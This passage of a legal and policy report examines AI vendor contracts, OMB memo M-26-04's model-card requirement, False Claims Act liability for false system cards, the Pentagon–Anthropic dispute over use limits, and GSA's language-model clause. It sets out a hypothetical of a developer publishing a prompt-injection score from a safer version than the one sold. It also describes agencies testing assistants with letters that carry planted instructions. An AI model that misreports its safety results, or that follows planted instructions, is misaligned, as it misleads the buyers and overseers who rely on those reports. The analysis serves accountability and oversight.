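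OpenAI and Anthropic both choose Irish law for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so a British hospital on these standard terms would probably have to argue its contract claim under Irish law. Ireland's Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 allows a company to exclude liability for misrepresentation only if the exclusion is fair and reasonable.

### Why vendors disclaim so much

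Vendors have good reasons to refuse to make general promises about output. The same model may read referral letters for a hospital and write jokes for a games company, and the vendor often doesn't know how a given customer uses it. The same request can produce different answers on different days. The customer also decides what the assistant can open, whom it can email and whether a person checks its work. In the hospital's case, a rule that the assistant could email only known addresses might have prevented the leak.

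A vendor that accepted liability for every customer's losses would also have to charge all of them more, because a customer paying $20,000 a month can lose millions. Through these higher prices, careful customers would subsidise careless ones.

Liability could also make system cards less useful. If every sentence could lead to a legal claim, lawyers would remove the frank ones, and buyers would lose their best public source on a model's faults. This is a serious objection to treating a whole card as a warranty.

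These arguments are much weaker for statements about the vendor's own conduct. OpenAI can promise that its monitoring is running without predicting what a model will write. In its standard agreement, it already promises to comply with a separate published document on security, the Security Measures. The customer can claim consequential damages up to the cap if OpenAI breaks that promise, and can end the agreement if OpenAI materially weakens the measures as a whole. OpenAI also gives customers an independent auditor's reports on its security when they ask. It could offer the same terms for the safeguards described in a system card.

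### Who can get better terms

Small customers rarely get the chance to ask for different terms. They accept OpenAI's agreement by clicking "I agree" or simply by using the service. OpenAI also rejects any terms that a customer adds to its own purchase order, so if a hospital writes "the vendor shall comply with its system card" there, the clause has no effect. The Future of Life Institute concluded in 2023 that smaller firms would probably lack the power to change such terms. Changing supplier would not help much, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google dominate the market and their terms are broadly alike.

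Under OpenAI's agreement, the order form prevails over the standard terms if they conflict, so a customer large enough to negotiate a signed order form would naturally seek a promise about safeguards there. Later changes to the standard terms generally don't apply to an order form that both sides have already signed, but customers who order through an automated web page don't get this protection.

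The edition of the agreement that GSA approved shows what a very large customer can obtain. OpenAI drops arbitration and no longer requires the customer to cover its legal costs. Material changes need both sides' signatures, and the twelve-month cap does not apply to fraud. If OpenAI discontinues a service, the customer gets a refund for the unused part. OpenAI made some of these changes because its usual terms conflicted with procurement law, so not all of them came from hard bargaining. The "as is" clause and the cap remained. A hospital would probably find it hard to remove terms that the US government accepted, although federal agencies can also write contract clauses that override a vendor's terms.

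Interviews also suggest that larger buyers are better able to negotiate changes to standard terms. For a 2012 study of cloud computing contracts, Hon, Millard and Walden confidentially interviewed more than 20 organisations, including providers, customers and law firms. Limits on liability were among the terms that customers most often tried to change, and large customers such as banks and governments had the most success. The study predates today's AI services, but their contracts are similar in form.

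Some public buyers never negotiate terms. Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven American cities and found that the cities often acquire AI outside the normal procurement process. A city that gets an AI tool through a free trial, or as a new feature in software it already uses, may accept the vendor's terms before any city employee has read them.

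## The White House memo that asks AI vendors for model cards

Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to ask for a model card or similar document when they buy a large language model. The requirement comes from memo M-26-04, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and purchasing. If the card turns out to be false, the False Claims Act gives an agency a remedy that a private hospital lacks. A company that knowingly lies to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false invoice. The memo makes a False Claims Act case over a system card somewhat easier, but much still depends on what the agency writes in its solicitation and contract.

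### What agencies must request

The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), carries out *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The memo sets out the order's two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, a model should not skew its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Neither principle concerns the dangers that safety frameworks address, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

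In every solicitation for a language model, agencies must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

Vought says the cards outline "all essential information" about the product, but he sets no minimum content and notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds.

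An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the model's system prompts (the standing instructions that shape its answers), the kinds of output its filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign regulator. A vendor selling somebody else's model may have to disclose any filters or fine-tuning it added. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the memo bans no particular model and that many developers already publish some of this information.

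The memo covers language models built into other software as well as those that agencies buy separately. It excludes national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command, although Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Trump issued separate instructions for national security AI in June 2026, which Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* summarises. The memo also exempts models under free open-source licences and AI that a contractor uses only for its own administration.

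New solicitations had to include the terms immediately. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and do so before extending them at the latest. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### Whether the card has to be true

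Vought mainly wants agencies to use the documents to check that a model complies with the two principles, but footnote 12 also allows agencies to use them "more broadly in the evaluation of offers" if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency that runs hospitals could therefore state in its solicitation that it will score bidders on the resistance to prompt injection reported in their cards, so the cards would help decide who wins the contract. If the agency leaves this out, it will find it harder to show later that it considered the figure important.

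Under the memo, agencies should also label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". A requirement is material if it matters enough to influence a decision to buy or pay. Vought says the label is meant to help agencies terminate a contract for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

He does not say whether the label covers the truth of a card or only its delivery. Read literally, it covers only delivery, because it applies to the lists of documents and information that agencies request, and the memo does not separately require a card to be accurate. A vendor that supplied a card with a false figure could argue that it had met the requirement. The agency would reply that a false card defeats its purpose, which is to let the agency judge whether the model complies with the principles. That reply is good for a false bias score but weaker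 for a false prompt-injection score, which has little to do with truth-seeking or neutrality. An agency that cares about safety results should score them in the solicitation and have the vendor certify that the card is accurate on a stated date.

### How agencies have applied the memo

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a full contract clause. The vendor must provide and maintain documentation of the system's capabilities, limitations and known risks. It must also give advance written notice of material changes, including to safety policies, that are reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of outputs. The clause makes compliance with the principles and these "transparency obligations" a condition of payment. If the vendor does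 not fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend features or pursue termination.

This clause comes closer to requiring an accurate card, since a vendor that knowingly omits a serious risk has not documented its "known risks". But the vendor's only express warranty is that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier, so it could reach a developer whose model another company sells. It doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

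Other agencies have written their own terms. The housing department has created five AI clauses, according to FedOps. The Pentagon issued its guidance in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*), about seven months after the deadline for updating policies. Contractors must respond within 15 business days to a written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials may adapt the model wording to each purchase's risk and complexity. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller companies from bidding. The General Services Administration's clause, issued in September 2026, requires only "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according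 to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

Merve Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the memo's aims but objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves, since they can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Because OMB set no minimum level of detail for cards, a vendor can comply with generic answers. Hickok's example is xAI, which first released Grok 4 without a system card and later published a card for Grok 4.1 that does not contain the word "bias". She also objects that the memo is lenient towards existing contracts, which most of the leading developers already had.

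Hickok is right about the model cards, and the memo gives an agency little basis for rejecting one that lacks detail. Her complaint that users' reports go mainly to the vendor is less convincing, because agencies must also set up their own reporting process. Agencies can also do their own testing. The Energy Department requires validation tests for accuracy, bias and security weaknesses before a system goes into use. If an agency relies on the vendor's own test results, its main protection is the penalty the vendor faces for lying about them.

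### What the government must prove under the False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to deal with suppliers who cheated the Union Army. A "claim" under the Act is a request for money, such as an invoice. A system card is not a claim, so the government has to connect a false card to the vendor's invoices. It can argue that the card was a false statement material to a false claim, or that the vendor won the contract by fraud, which makes every invoice under that contract a false claim. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the government must prove falsity, knowledge and materiality.

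An invoice can be false even if the vendor delivered something and charged the agreed price. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a health provider had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, for treatment by unqualified staff. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be misleading if it describes the service but doesn't disclose that the provider broke an important requirement. Lawyers call this implied false certification.

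According to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a federal appeals court held in *Lynn v. City of Detroit* (April 2026) that a promise of future compliance cannot support a false-certification claim. The city's certification said that it "agrees to comply" with federal rules. A developer's statement that it will review its safety framework every year would probably fail for the same reason, but a statement that it completed a particular test last month could support a claim if it were false.

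The government must also show that the vendor knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the risk. The Supreme Court held in *SuperValu* (2023) that this depends on what the company actually believed. A company that knew its claim was wrong cannot defend itself with a reasonable interpretation that its lawyers devised afterwards. In *Sheldon v. Allergan Sales* (2026), a drug manufacturer had asked a federal agency to change a pricing rule, and the agency refused. Gibson Dunn reports that an appeals court treated this exchange as support for the allegation that the manufacturer knew its prices broke the rule. In an AI case, the equivalent might be a tester's message warning managers that a published score was wrong.

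Materiality is likely to be the hardest element to prove in a claim based on a system card. The Act defines a material statement as one with "a natural tendency to influence, or be capable of influencing" payment. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" and said that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. Minor violations are not material. If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing of the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

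Fox Rothschild applies this reasoning to recent contract clauses on diversity programmes, which state that they are material under the Act. The firm doubts that this statement will be enough unless agencies also enforce the clauses, for instance by auditing contractors or refusing payment, and notes that courts have yet to rule on the point. The same doubt applies to the label in M-26-04, which Vought designed for terminating contracts. The label is useful evidence, but records showing that an agency had rejected a bidder or withheld a payment over an inaccurate card would be stronger.

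A company that loses usually pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The Justice Department adjusts the penalties for inflation, and in 2025 they ranged from $14,308 to $28,619. Many small claims can therefore lead to large penalties. Gibson Dunn describes a pharmacy kickback case in which a March 2026 judgment against a salesman totaled about $31 million, including about $14.7 million in penalties.

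Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and normally receive between 15% and 30% of what it recovers. They are often current or former employees, who may have seen internal messages that an outside buyer cannot get. *The Top FCA Developments Of 2025* (McLaughlin, Gorton and colleagues, 2026) reports that private individuals filed 1,297 of the 1,698 new cases in fiscal year 2025. The future of these private suits is uncertain because a federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that they violate the Constitution. An appeals court heard the challenge in December 2025 and had not ruled by mid-March 2026.

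### Settlements over false security scores

The closest comparison for a false system card comes from cybersecurity. McLaughlin and colleagues count nine False Claims Act settlements in 2025 over cybersecurity failures, totaling more than $50 million, over three times the previous year's amount. These settlements do not bind later courts and were reached without a trial loss, but they show which cases the Justice Department is willing to pursue.

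In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a lawsuit brought by its former head of security. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information must assess their own security against a federal standard with 110 controls and report the score to the Pentagon. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, out of a maximum of 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was -142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

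Georgia Tech's research arm agreed in September 2025 to pay $875,000 to settle a case about its work for the Air Force and a Pentagon research agency. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team brought the case, and the government joined it. The government alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research had failed to install, update or run antivirus tools until December 2021, and that the university had reported a security score for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment instead of the systems that held the protected information. An AI developer could do something similar by testing a model with one set of safeguards and selling it with another.

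Other settlements concern false test results for ordinary products. In February 2026, two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over allegations that they had skipped required tests for federally funded roads in Ohio and submitted data copied from earlier results. Gibson Dunn lists this among the half-year's main settlements.

These cases were easier to bring than a case over a system card would be, because the government had required the test, specified the method and told contractors to report the result. It could then compare the reported score with the correct one. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, and two honest companies can reach very different figures for the same model, so a claim is most promising where the developer misreports its own result or the agency has specified the test.

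### A false result in a system card

Suppose a federal agency that runs hospitals pays a developer $6 million to use an AI assistant for a year, billed in twelve monthly invoices of $500,000. The agency's solicitation asked for a system card, required at least 99% resistance to prompt injection in the developer's tests, and gave extra points for higher scores. The developer's card reports 99.8%, but that result came from a version with an extra filter, which the developer removed before release because it slowed the product down. The version on sale scored 94%. The head of testing had told managers this in writing before they submitted the bid.

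The government could prove falsity, because the card presented the 99.8% figure as a result for the product on offer. The written warning is strong evidence of knowledge. The case for materiality is also strong if the agency used footnote 12, since a truthful card would then have disqualified the bid. If the agency only collected the card along with the tutorials, the developer could argue that nobody there would have acted differently had the card been truthful.

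If the developer had instead misconfigured a test, as OpenAI did with its HealthBench scores for Astra, the government would struggle to prove knowledge. But if the developer later discovered the mistake and kept sending invoices without correcting the card, it could be liable for those invoices.

The sum at stake depends mainly on how much more the agency paid than the assistant was worth. The table uses the highest penalty in the 2025 range, which totals $343,428 for twelve invoices.

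| What the court finds | Loss | Triple damages | Total with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency lost nothing | $0 | $0 | $343,428 |
| The assistant was worth a quarter less than its price | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | $4,843,428 |
| The assistant was worthless to the agency | $6 million | $18 million | $18,343,428 |

The developer's maximum exposure is therefore about $18.3 million. The middle row is more realistic if the assistant handled most letters correctly, and it is still about 80% of the contract price. A private hospital with an ordinary contract claim could usually recover no more than about one year's fees. It can't use the Act to recover its own losses, because the Act protects public money. A state hospital might be able to use a similar state law. Gibson Dunn notes that most states have some kind of false claims statute, though some cover only Medicaid.

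### The vendor's defences

A developer would probably argue first that the agency knew how uncertain AI performance is. Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect this to make materiality hard to prove, because agencies knowingly accept some inaccuracy when they buy a new technology. They also expect companies to say that nobody knew about a fault because it emerged from the model itself. Both arguments would be strong if the assistant performed worse in the agency's hospitals than in the developer's tests, especially if the card had warned that it might. They don't help a developer that knew its test result and published a different number. An agency that accepts the risk of a model failing one time in a hundred has not thereby accepted a false report of how often it failed.

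The developer could also point out that the agency kept paying. Suppose hospital staff measured 94% in their own tests in the third month and told the contracting officer. If the agency then paid the remaining invoices in full, it would have a much weaker case. An agency that discovers a false figure should therefore object in writing and consider withholding payment, though this can be difficult if its hospitals depend on the product.

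A developer might also cite the government's treatment of other vendors. Hickok writes that a coalition including her own organisation warned OMB that Grok violated the executive order, and gave examples of conspiratorial and inflammatory output. She says agencies expanded its use anyway. A court may doubt that the principles matter to payment if agencies routinely pay for models they know break them, though Hickok's account does not prove that any agency knowingly paid for a violation.

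If the agency had bought the assistant through a reseller, the reseller would have sent the invoices, probably without knowing the figure was false. The developer could still be liable, because the Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another person to submit a false claim. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a subcontractor supplied falsely marked electronic tubes to a company that used them in radio kits for the Army. The Supreme Court held the subcontractor liable for one penalty for each of its three shipments, not for each of the main contractor's 35 invoices. A developer that gave a reseller one false card might similarly owe one penalty instead of twelve, plus triple damages.

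The government would also have to show that the developer could foresee the use of its card in a federal bid. This is easy if the developer sent the card to the reseller for that purpose, and harder if the reseller downloaded it from a public website. Vought acknowledges that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. Agencies can reduce the problem by requiring a signed statement from the developer about the card's accuracy.

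Lawyers have warned vendors about such cases for some time. *Flag On The Field* (Lee, 2026) argues that violating the principles could lead to liability under the Act, particularly if federal employees report bad outputs through the channels the memo requires. But no False Claims Act case over a system card appears to be public. In November 2025, Fina and Suzor predicted cases against AI contractors but identified none over a card, and Gibson Dunn's list of settlements and judgments of $2 million or more from the first half of 2026 contains none. Someone may already have filed one, because private suits under the Act stay secret for at least 60 days, and often much longer, while the government investigates.

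## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use restrictions

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop two of its published commitments. Anthropic did not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no person involved. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September. A powerful customer can therefore weaken a commitment as well as enforce it, and may do so in a contract that other customers never see.

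### What the Pentagon's terms allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of the relationship is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

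By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence gathering. Anthropic also permitted weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Government users sometimes need such exceptions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some staff prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

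Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two remaining limits, and Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The monitoring software on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gave prompts a risk score but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or their scores, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the policy.

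### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. They had 180 days, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

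Anthropic agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

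The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no statute gave him that power. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Treasury and the State Department also ordered their staff to stop using Claude.

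Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. WFTV's *Anthropic sues Trump administration seeking to undo 'supply chain risk' designation*, an Associated Press report, describes the designation as the government's first known use of the label against an American company. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Within days of the designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, and from the lists and marketplaces it uses to buy technology.

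Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

### Two lawsuits and two results

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that Congress had meant covert attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated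 the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. But she stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, considered the more broadly worded Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the judges declined to suspend the exclusion while they heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

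On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority found that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

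Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or hostile acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. Otherwise, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked. National Law Review notes that the majority's reading could even cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Henderson's reading seems better because almost every software supplier deliberately controls what its product does, and Congress probably did not mean to treat them all as security risks.

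The ruling also gives developers a reason to publish less. The majority cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and system cards contain many such admissions. A developer that describes in detail how it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests gives the Pentagon evidence for a designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably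 grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Unless that happens, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Some contractors may drop Claude altogether, because it is unclear whether the ban covers uses that only indirectly support a defence contract, such as an accounting tool.

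### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's main argument is that nobody elected Anthropic, whereas voters elect the president, Congress makes the laws, and courts can enforce them. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A Pentagon official quoted in Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses.

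There is also a practical argument against the restrictions. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which RedState identifies from the court record as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

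In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the two limits on different grounds. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

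On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent this. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it.

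Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to DW. If so, accepting the limits would have changed little in practice. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set them at all.

That objection is strong when a commander might have to call a company in the middle of an operation. It is much weaker against a fixed limit that the buyer can read before signing, since a buyer who dislikes the limit can go elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers and offered to help it move to another one. Anthropic was free to set its terms but had no right to the Pentagon's business. Still, the Pentagon could have ended the contract without also trying to cut Anthropic off from other customers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted by ASIS International, thinks Congress should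 decide which values to build into military AI. Legislation would be better than leaving the question to contract negotiators.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal as Anthropic's collapsed. TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation* reports that the OpenAI deal's original wording would have allowed the uses Anthropic feared, and that OpenAI quickly changed it after criticism. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal, writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Amodei, who as a competitor was not a neutral judge, told his staff in a leaked memo that the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon were "safety theater".

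Google and xAI also won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in 2025. Hegseth's order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any developer that has signed one since the 180-day deadline passed in July has presumably accepted "any lawful use" or similar terms. In March the General Services Administration drafted a clause that would have extended a similar requirement to other agencies.

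OpenAI and Google had already loosened their public rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A careful buyer could have noticed both changes because they were public. An exception in one customer's contract is much harder to detect, because the published policy can stay the same.

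### What a published restriction tells other customers

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of commitment than anything in its policies, because the company risked billions of dollars to keep its word. But the refusal concerned only two restrictions. Anthropic had already waived others for the Pentagon and offered to waive most of the rest, and in the same month it dropped its promise to pause training. A buyer should not assume that Anthropic would defend every published commitment as firmly.

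An acceptable use policy sets out a developer's default terms, but readers can learn little from it about what the developer allows a particular customer to do. A hospital that had read only Anthropic's public policy could not have known which uses the company allowed the Pentagon. Many of the details became public only because the dispute went to court.

A waiver for the military matters little to most hospitals, since it doesn't change how an assistant reads referral letters. It matters more to a city that has assured its residents that its AI supplier does not support mass surveillance. The city would probably have no claim if the developer waived that restriction for another customer, because the developer does not promise in its policy to hold every customer to it.

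The city could ask the developer to state in the contract whether any customer is exempt from a named restriction, to give notice of new exemptions, and to let the city leave without penalty if the city objects. A developer may be unable to discuss classified work, but it could disclose that some government customers have exemptions.

Buyers also need to plan for a supplier that keeps its published commitments and loses access to part of the market as a result. A hospital's software vendor that also works for the Pentagon may replace Claude with another model to protect its defence contracts. The system card the hospital's staff read before signing would then describe a model the hospital no longer uses. The hospital should require notice before any change of model, the new model's system card, and time to test the new model before it handles patients' letters.

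## The federal contract clause for language models

A week after the Pentagon's deadline to Anthropic passed, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a contract clause that would have made a similar demand of other AI vendors. GSA has since rewritten the clause (552.239-7001) twice. The final text, issued on 28 September 2026, very likely no longer restricts what a vendor's model may refuse to do. It requires a vendor that materially weakens a safeguard to tell the agency within seven days, regardless of what the vendor has published about that safeguard, but it doesn't make system cards binding.

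### What happened to the ban on refusals

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all kinds of AI. It would have given agencies a licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have prohibited the system from refusing requests on the basis of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the model's supplier.

GSA did not define those policies. An acceptable use policy is plainly one, and a safety framework arguably is too, because the developer decides most of what goes into it. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor could therefore have kept refusals that the model learned in training, but might have had to remove a separate filter that blocks requests. Developers use such filters to meet some of their published commitments, including those on biological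 weapons. If a filter had blocked an agency's lawful request, the vendor would have had to break either its contract or its commitment.

Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as background to the draft. But the dispute can't explain the whole clause, because GSA had already circulated a version in January, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026).

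GSA meant to add the clause that spring to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies order commercial products. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that GSA delayed this after companies asked for more time to comment. On 17 June, GSA published a second draft, limited to large language models. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA had removed both the ban on refusals and the "any lawful purpose" licence. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* covers the September changes and does not mention the return of either provision.

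### How the final clause works

According to Mondaq, the clause applies if the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. An assistant that reads referral letters for a federal hospital meets both conditions. The clause normally doesn't cover a consultant who uses a chatbot to help write a report for the hospital, or a seller whose product has a minor AI feature.

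The June draft exempted models embedded in a "common commercial product". ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), submitted on behalf of smaller technology companies, pointed out the odd result that ChatGPT might be common enough to escape the clause while a specialist medical model would have to comply. GSA's clause now expressly covers chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

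If the federal clause conflicts with a vendor's policies, terms of service or click-through agreement, the federal clause prevails. A federal customer can insist on its notice periods, whatever the vendor's standard terms allow. But the vendor's terms still apply where there is no conflict. For example, an entire-agreement clause in those terms could keep a system card out of the contract unless the agency has added the card to it.

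GSA also states that the clause supplements FAR 52.212-4, the government's standard terms for buying commercial products. Those terms have long included a warranty that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. An agency can therefore strengthen a warranty claim by describing the purpose precisely, for example as reading letters that come from unknown senders and may contain hidden instructions. The terms have also excluded consequential damages, except where an express warranty provides for them.

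The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a model's bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. In March, GSA had proposed letting agencies run their own benchmarks on the live system at any time, with tools supplied by the contractor. An agency can learn more from such tests than from a system card, because they measure the product as its own staff use it. If it doubts a developer's figure for prompt injection, it can send its own assistant letters with planted instructions and count how often the assistant follows them.

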